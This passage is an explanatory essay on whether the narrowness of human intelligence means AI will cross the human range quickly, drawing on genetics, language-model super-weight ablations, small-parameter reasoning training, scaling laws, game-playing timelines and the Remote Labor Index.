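The 90% and 20% are invented and favor the narrow-range argument. Even so, someone who is fairly sure that mutation would produce the variation anyway should raise their estimate only from 50% to 52%.

For the lower part of the range, m must be close to 1. A fault in any one of hundreds of genes can cause intellectual disability, and new faults arise in every generation, so we can learn almost nothing about how hard it is to design a better mind from the existence of people with IQs of 40.

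The ordinary range is less clear. Grace's argument relies on harmful mutations, but rare harmful variants explain only a small part of the differences between adults' scores, and they may not be enough to produce the gap between 90 and 120. However, common variants with tiny effects would also produce a spread in almost any trait that depends on thousands of genes, even one that is hard to improve by design. These variants do show that a human brain can be improved in many small ways, which is mild evidence that the distance is short, but they are useful only to someone whose brain already works.

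AI Impacts suggests other evidence that would be more informative. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new changes to the brain's architecture, such changes would be fairly easy to find. If people became much more intelligent by using more energy for thinking, enlarging a mind might work well. Both kinds of evidence concern how intelligence improves, which a list of the ways brains fail cannot show.

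### A language model with one number missing

Researchers can test more directly in machines whether a small physical difference means a small amount of design work. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text using billions of numbers called weights. Its makers set these weights by training the model on a huge amount of writing. Researchers can change a single weight and test the model again.

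Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. When they set one particular weight to zero, the model produced gibberish. When they instead removed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the first, it hardly changed. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on other models:

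| Model | Weights removed | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | Average of seven tests | 70.1% | 35.1% |
| Llama-7B | 7,000 others | Average of seven tests | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | School science questions | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | School science questions | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | School science questions | 73.3% | 60.5% |

The science questions have four possible answers, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing.

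The crucial weight in Llama-7B sits near the start of the model, where it greatly amplifies one signal that then passes through all the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to very common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model's top prediction was "cold", at 81%, while the damaged model's was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues put the large signal back by hand without restoring the weight, the model recovered only about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also do something else.

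Not every model is known to be this fragile. Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five other models and found no harm, but the crucial weight is often not the largest, so these models may still have one. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested models that send each word to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Removing the weights that seemed most likely to be crucial from four such models stopped only one, Qwen3-MoE, from producing coherent text. Wesel suspects that the others kept working because their training spreads the work more evenly, but he did not test this.

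The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes how little computation it took to repair a damaged model. With one of its roughly one billion weights deleted, OLMo-1B placed Tokyo in the ocean. Training a small patch to a single row of weights for 400 steps on a laptop undid about 93% of the damage, as measured by how well the model predicted text, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan. The patch spread the repair over many other weights rather than simply restoring the deleted one. The training required the intact model, because it worked by copying that model's predictions.

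The damaged Mistral-7B and a few lines of code that pick answers at random both get about a quarter of the science questions right, so the performance distance between them on that test is close to zero. Restoring one number would bring Mistral-7B's score to 80%, while getting there from the random program would take a whole training run and the years of research that made such a run possible. A test score alone cannot distinguish these two cases, but an AI that is improving from below is not a finished model with one number missing.

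As with genes, adjusting the weights that do the most harm when they fail is also a poor way to improve a model. Yu and colleagues found that making these weights somewhat larger raised accuracy by only a minuscule amount. When Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B further on the science questions but let only its largest weights change, its score fell from 61% to about 25%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised the score to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

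### Could a machine become a better instance of its own design?

The reader who objected to the dead-brain comparison also used Grace's distinction to argue against her. The reader suggested that computers, too, might quickly become better instances of one design, and that the range of ability a single design allows could be even wider than the human range.

Grace replied that a broken object is quick to improve only because someone already has the good design. The leading AI system is "by definition the best AI we have designed". She thought it would be strange if its makers had put a lot of effort into a good design but only had broken versions of it that were easy to fix.

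Her reply assumes that developers get most of what a design can offer, but recent experiments suggest that they sometimes don't. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model with 7.6 billion weights, and froze all of them. They then added 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in total, each of which shifts many weights together in a fixed pattern. The model tried to solve mathematical word problems, and training adjusted the 13 numbers to strengthen whatever had led to correct answers. Its score on those problems rose from 76% to 91%.

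Part of that gain may come from learning the test's answer format, because the same model scored 88% on these problems in a different set-up without this training. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six sets of mathematical problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

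In a second example, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (*Tina*, 2025) improved the reasoning performance of a small existing model by more than 20%. They spent about $9 on training and testing their best version.

These results support the reader's view more than Grace's. A tiny change brought out a good deal of unused ability in a model that its makers regarded as finished, so the best system anyone has built may not be the best version of its design.

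But the model had to have the ability already. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training mostly amplifies what a model can do and adds little that is new. They also found that Llama models needed larger changes than Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems during its original training. Finding even a small change took many attempts. A single training run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in total. For each size of change, Morris and colleagues ran the training three times at each of seven speeds, which comes to nearly two million attempts.

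A trick like this also produces a gain only once, because developers then apply it to every new model and the next gain has to come from something else. Easy fixes can therefore make AI progress faster and more uneven than Grace expected. But they would take a model from the bottom of the human range to the top only if it already had the abilities of a model at the top, and the similarity of human brains is no reason to think it would.

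### Why do brains of similar size differ so much?

Developers can also improve an existing design by making it bigger. As a language model grows, its average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls along a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law:

loss = constant × size^(−a)

The exponent a is small, so the loss falls slowly as a model grows. If each doubling of size lowers the loss by 5%, lowering it by 20% through size alone would take a model about 20 times as large.

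If brains follow a similar law, ordinary differences in brain size should hardly matter. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. The largest was 1.43 times the size of the smallest, or about half a doubling, which would lower the loss by less than 3%. Yet some people make scientific discoveries and others find simple puzzles very hard. This gap has at least four possible explanations.

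One explanation is that a small difference in loss makes a large difference in what someone can do. A task with 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, succeeds 37% of the time, and halving the error rate raises that to 61%. But lowering the error rate by 3%, from 1% to 0.97%, raises it only to about 38%. This explanation would be enough only if a great many useful tasks became possible within a very narrow range of loss.

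The way we measure differences between people probably makes them look larger than they are. IQ tests leave out everything that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a friend's face, and everything that nobody can do. It is hard to believe that this is the whole explanation, because people also differ in their ability to do things that matter a great deal by any standard, such as inventing a vaccine.

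The third explanation is that people differ for reasons unrelated to size, such as harmful mutations that add noise to the brain's signals. Noise would damage long chains of reasoning, where errors build up, more than quick recognition. It would also slow reactions, because a person would need longer to be sure of what they had seen. Carriers of a faulty copy of KDM5B do reason less well and react more slowly. On this view, a brain with no harmful mutations would be more capable than any that has ever existed. But mutation load seems to explain only a small part of the ordinary range, so this explanation fits the disorders better than it fits the difference between an IQ of 90 and one of 120.

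Finally, people's brains may differ slightly in architecture, so that some learn more than others from the same number of neurons and the same experience. Large architectural differences should show up on brain scans, and they would tend to sort people into separate types instead of a smooth bell curve. Small differences would be harder to see and could produce the bell curve. For example, thousands of common genetic variants might each slightly alter how fast synapses change or how many connections a neuron keeps. Engineers adjust similar settings when they train a model, such as how much it changes after each error.

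Some mixture of the last two explanations fits the genetics best. If that is right, the differences between people mostly reflect how well a brain of a given size works, while AI developers have often made progress by adding size and data. Matching a small difference between human brains might then require a twentyfold increase in a machine's size and data, or a change in training that nobody has discovered yet. Either way, the similarity of human brains would not predict how long that improvement takes.

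### How long have machines taken?

The prediction from the third step of the argument can be checked. AI Impacts looked at games, where machines have already crossed the human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to get from a rating of 1300, that of a weak club player, to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the distance between beginners and top professionals. Checkers programs took about forty years to get from challenging a decent amateur to beating one of the best players in history.

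Games may be a misleading sample of tasks because, as readers of Alexander's post pointed out, people arrange contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. Nobody holds such contests in compiling spreadsheets, for example. Machines spend longest at a human level in tasks where the human range is wide, so those tasks are the most likely to attract attention.

Alexander accepted the figures but thought that mutation explained only why people differ, not why their differences should look large beside the gap between a person and a mouse. He suggested that humans might be so far beyond other animals that there is plenty of room for variation below the top. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale for all animals, a chimpanzee 20, the least able human 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee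 after five years and the least able human after twelve and a half, but would need another 37 and a half years to match Einstein.

Alexander noted that this idea also has a less reassuring side, because if evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. One of Grace's readers similarly argued that human brains probably use much the same methods as other mammals' brains, so a machine with a mammal's vision might be most of the way to superhuman AI. Grace replied that one big insight rarely produces a sudden jump, and that she knew of only about five cases in any technology where progress jumped ahead by 15 years or more. Genetic disorders have little bearing on Alexander's and the reader's arguments, which depend on differences between species.

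Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross his human range. He added that it still took only about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history.

The best evidence on speed now comes from paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each AI result with one that a paid professional produced, and count the projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By the middle of 2026 the top score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put it at 41.3%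 in November. The index does not cover the whole human range, because it compares machines only with professionals, and equal rises in the score need not mean equal rises in ability. But it measures machines directly on paid work, and its scores are dated. An inference from brains has to assume that few design changes separate similar brains, and that engineers will make those changes quickly. The index needs neither assumption, so it deserves far more weight. The top score rose 39 percentage points in thirteen months, which is much faster than progress in chess was but much slower than a jump from an average person to Einstein overnight.
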